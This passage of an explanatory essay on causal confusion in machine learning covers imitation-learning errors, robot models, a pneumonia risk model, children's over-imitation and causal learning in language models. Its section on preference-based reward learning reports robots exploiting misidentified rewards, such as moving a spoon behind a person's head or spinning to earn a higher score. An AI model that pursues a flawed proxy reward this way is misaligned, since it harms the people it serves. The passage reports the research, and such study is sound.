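2. During training, the method hides a random set of features each time and tells the network which ones are hidden. A single network thereby learns how to act under every graph.
3. To choose between the graphs, the network can act. It performs the task using one set of features, records its total score, and tries again with another set. A regression estimates how much each feature helps, so the network doesn't have to try every combination.
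4. Alternatively, the network can ask the expert. The method finds situations in which different graphs recommend different actions, and the expert says what to do in them.

Letting the network drive breaks the correlation between the brake light and the right action, so a network that relies on the light will drive badly and get a low score. Asking the expert also works, because the expert can judge situations that never came up in the recordings, such as a lit brake light on an empty road.

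On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, acting and asking the expert both identified the true causes. Acting took tens of attempts, while a rival method needed about 1,500 to do as well on the hopping task. In the Atari games, acting helped but asking the expert did not.

The remedy also depends on how the network represents its input. When De Haan and colleagues scrambled the features of the hill-climbing task so that each number mixed causes with irrelevant information, the results got worse. They did not test the remedy on realistic driving. Letting the network act may also be a poor option there, because someone could get hurt while it learns that the brake light is not a cause.

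### Driving and robots in 2025 and 2026

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this family of errors "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and mentions two well-known forms. A driving network that receives the car's speed as input may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a network that receives information about the recent past may simply repeat its last action.

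In their example, a small network corrects a large robot model. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had planned. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised this to 95% when the network was given the scene and only the size of the planned movement. When it was also given the planned action, the success rate fell to 40%.

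Guo and colleagues prove that when the small network is given the planned action as input, it has to learn the whole task from scratch. They call this causal confusion and write that no amount of data would remove it. But even if their proof holds, a network with enough data might still learn the operator's actions correctly. The failure may have more to do with a shortage of examples than with the network mistaking what causes those actions.

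Robots that follow instructions have a related problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training in which the word "red" always went with a downward movement. When the red object was at the top, the word prompted a downward movement and the picture an upward one, and the robot could stall. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also discusses instructions that trigger familiar movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), by contrast, robots followed a visual cue when it conflicted with the instruction. In all these cases the word, the picture and the movement had gone together in training, so the training data could not show whether the word or the picture should determine the movement.

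Some new methods reduce the problem without letting the robot experiment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes robots trained to focus on features that stay relevant when the setting changes. They succeeded 69.1% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, a test that varies things like the camera's viewpoint, compared with 57.7% for the best alternative. More general models can do better. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time on a hard part of the same test, and 99.6% after they added an operator's corrections to its prompt.

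Tracking experts' eyes is another way to find out what matters to them. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving, then trained networks to respond most strongly to the places where the experts had looked. Their method's improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than the next best method's in driving and 179% larger in the games. This is still learning by observation, but gaze gives information about causes that actions alone do not. That information is imperfect, because experts sometimes look at things that don't affect what they do.

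Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether driving models respond to the causes of accidents. They edited videos of the moments before a crash to hide either the object that caused it, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. One model with three billion parameters changed about 46% of its decisions in each of the three cases.

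Training that model to write out what would have happened otherwise mostly made it more cautious and did not make it more selective. It chose to slow down or stop in 69% of ordinary driving videos, up from 25%. However, all the models in this study were small (at most seven billion parameters). A model that changes nearly half of its decisions when some background disappears may also be too unstable for this test to detect any response to the cause.

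### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned from the records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying.

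Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary patients die, and that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients. A hospital that used this figure to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, who most needed treatment. The model predicts how many asthma patients die under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if it changed that care.

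A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers did not use it on patients. The asthma rule had come from a different program that printed its rules, and they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor separately, so doctors can find and remove misleading ones. This safeguard is useful, but it relies on doctors already knowing why asthma patients do well.

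*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses another medical case. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position varied between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. A doctor would see at once that the token is irrelevant, but would expect a model to use asthma.

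### Learning what people want from their choices

A robot can also learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Someone says which of two attempts is better, and a network learns to give each attempt a score, called a reward. The usual formula for the chance that attempt B beats attempt A is

P(B preferred to A) = e<sup>r(B)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

where r is the reward. Two attempts with equal rewards each have a 50% chance. The robot then practises until it finds behaviour with a high reward. Developers use much the same method to train language models.

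In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated tasks with 52,326 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the researchers could check what the network had missed.

| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
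|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were accurate on new comparisons but led the robot to act badly. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so a smaller distance in front of the mouth meant a better attempt. The network learned to reward a lower number rather than one closer to zero. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth would count as +10, one at the mouth as 0, and one behind the head as a negative number, which would earn an even higher reward. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

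The spoon's position does matter, so this is not quite the brake-light error. The network used a real cause but learned the wrong relation for it, and nothing in its examples contradicted that relation. The reaching task is a closer parallel. Faster movement was weakly correlated with higher rewards in the training examples, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped a great deal in that task, but not in the feeding task.

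Hiding a real cause also hurt performance. When the reward network had no information about the food, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, because its reward still depended on whether the person got fed.

A correct reward does not guarantee success either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Players trained by reward can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

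### Children who copy pointless steps

People also copy actions that have no effect. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then got the reward through an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied the whole sequence. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children mostly kept it, which psychologists call over-imitation.

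Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children copy unnecessary actions because of a causal error. On their account, children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary, even when they could work out that some are not. Children in their experiments kept copying after the researchers had trained them to spot unnecessary steps and told them to leave those steps out. They copied much less when the useless action involved an object that did not touch the box. This fits the causal explanation, since people seldom expect one thing to move another without contact.

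Others think that children are learning how people do things. In a 2012 study by Ben Kenward, children aged three and five watched a puppet leave out the unnecessary action. Most of them protested, even after the puppet had got the prize. If they had thought the action was needed to get the prize, the puppet's success should have changed their minds. They seem to have believed that the puppet ought to do it anyway, just as a child might believe that nobody should eat until everyone has sat down.

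Both explanations may apply, to different children or different tasks. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) found that four-year-olds copied more of a sequence when the adult seemed to know how the toy worked, and more often used only the effective steps when the adult seemed not to. This is a sensible way to learn, because a knowledgeable adult usually has a reason for each step. A child who copies someone washing their hands before cooking benefits from the habit long before learning about germs.

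The network with the brake light similarly treats whatever accompanies the expert's actions as useful. But the social explanation cannot apply to it, because it has no concept of a custom. It also uses the light as a cue to act, whereas the children copied an action. A closer human parallel would be a learner driver who watched an instructor brake and thought the dashboard light was the signal to do so. Few people would make that mistake, because they already know what dashboard lights are for.

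### What observations leave open

All these learners could have done better with the right experiment or background knowledge. Some researchers go further and argue that a learner that only observes can never learn causes. They base this argument on the causal hierarchy theorem, the mathematical result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned at the start.

For almost any system, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. Exceptions exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

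Two variables are enough for an example. Suppose that the light is a little unreliable, and that 100 moments from a drive look like this:

| | Expert braking | Expert not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18 | 2 |
| Light off | 2 | 78 |

The expert is braking in 90% of the moments when the light is on, and in 20% of all moments. The rates in the table could arise because braking turns on the light or because the light makes the expert brake. Switching the light on by hand would distinguish the two, since the expert would still brake 20% of the time in the first case but 90% in the second. Timing might not distinguish them, because the light also comes on before the expert's next moment of braking.

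The theorem applies to a learner with no assumptions about the causal graph. Someone who knows how cars work can rule out the second story immediately. Pearl had already written in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", by which he meant systems that fit data without a model of what causes what. But a language model can learn from the car's manual as well as from tables like this one.

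### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that a language model that answers causal questions correctly is repeating knowledge that people put into the text, like a parrot. A table of weather stations contains a correlation between altitude and temperature, but a book may contain the sentence "It gets colder as you climb because the air is thinner." A model that has learned which words go together can reproduce that sentence without working out anything about mountains. Zečević and colleagues call this learning correlations between causal facts. They tested several early models, including GPT-3, and judged them weak even at repeating causal knowledge.

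Chi and colleagues make a related argument based on how language models produce text. A model predicts each word from the words before it, but a sentence can put the effect before the cause, as in "The school closed because of the rain." They conclude that generating text this way prevents models from properly learning causal relations. But a model does not have to treat earlier words as causes of later ones. It can process the whole sentence before answering a question about it, and the word "because" makes the direction clear.

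The parrot argument is better, but it does not show that models lack causal knowledge. Most people know that smoking causes cancer only because someone told them. Text also contains the results of many interventions, from randomized trials to someone pressing a button. A reader of a trial report learns what an intervention did without carrying it out, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out this kind of learning. Learning this way does require that the reports are accurate and that the reader can tell which ones to trust. The research on health news shows that many reports present a correlation as a cause.

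A better test is whether a model can go beyond its training data. GPT-5.5's high scores on causal questions with invented words suggest that it can apply causal rules to unfamiliar variables, but not that it could discover a causal graph on its own.

### Learning to experiment by watching

A passive learner might also learn how to find causes. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert, without letting it act during training. In each recording, the expert faced a new causal system, experimented by changing variables, and then used the results to reach a goal.

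Certain causal links never appeared in the recordings. When the researchers let the network act in systems with these links, it experimented, found the links and used them. It could not have memorised them, so it must have learned something general about how to experiment and use the results.

In other tasks, several features always occurred together in training, so it was impossible to tell from the recordings alone which one mattered. Networks that also learned to predict written explanations of the right answers relied on the feature mentioned in the explanations. A language model trained only to predict text could also apply a strategy of experimenting when given a few examples with explanations.

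These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network got its information about each new system by intervening in it. They depend on recordings of good experiments and a learner that can act later. The brake-light network had neither advantage, because an expert driver does not switch the light on and off to see what happens, and the network could not run tests before it had to drive. Even a learner that can run experiments may run them badly, as some language models did on the blicket machine.

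### What good decisions under change require

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes good decisions even after a wide range of interventions on its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. They also proved that a perfect agent must have learned the exact model.

A simplified example shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a lamp is lit. Pressing a switch lights the lamp with probability p, which is more than 0.5. We tell the agent that we will press the switch with probability q, and otherwise turn the lamp off by hand. The lamp will be lit with probability q × p, so a perfect agent bets on "lit" only when q × p is more than 0.5. We raise q slowly and see when the agent changes its bet. If it switches to "lit" at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The agent's bets show how strongly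 the switch affects the lamp, and an agent with the wrong value of p would have changed its bet at the wrong point. With enough different interventions, we can recover the whole causal model this way.

The proof assumes that the agent knows about each change, that the changes are varied enough, and that they affect which decision is best. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the other things that determine its payoff. A bet on a lamp meets this last condition, but braking does not, because it changes what happens next on the road. The causal model may exist only in the sense that someone could work it out from the agent's choices, without being stored anywhere inside the agent.

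The theorem does not show how an agent could acquire such a model. If observations alone cannot determine the causal graph, an agent with only observations and no other assumptions cannot be reliable under all these changes. The brake-light network is an extreme case, since it fails as soon as its own actions replace the expert's. Language models have had far more varied training, but the tests described so far change only a few things at a time, such as the names of variables or the order of the answers, so they cannot show whether a model handles enough kinds of change for the theorem to apply.
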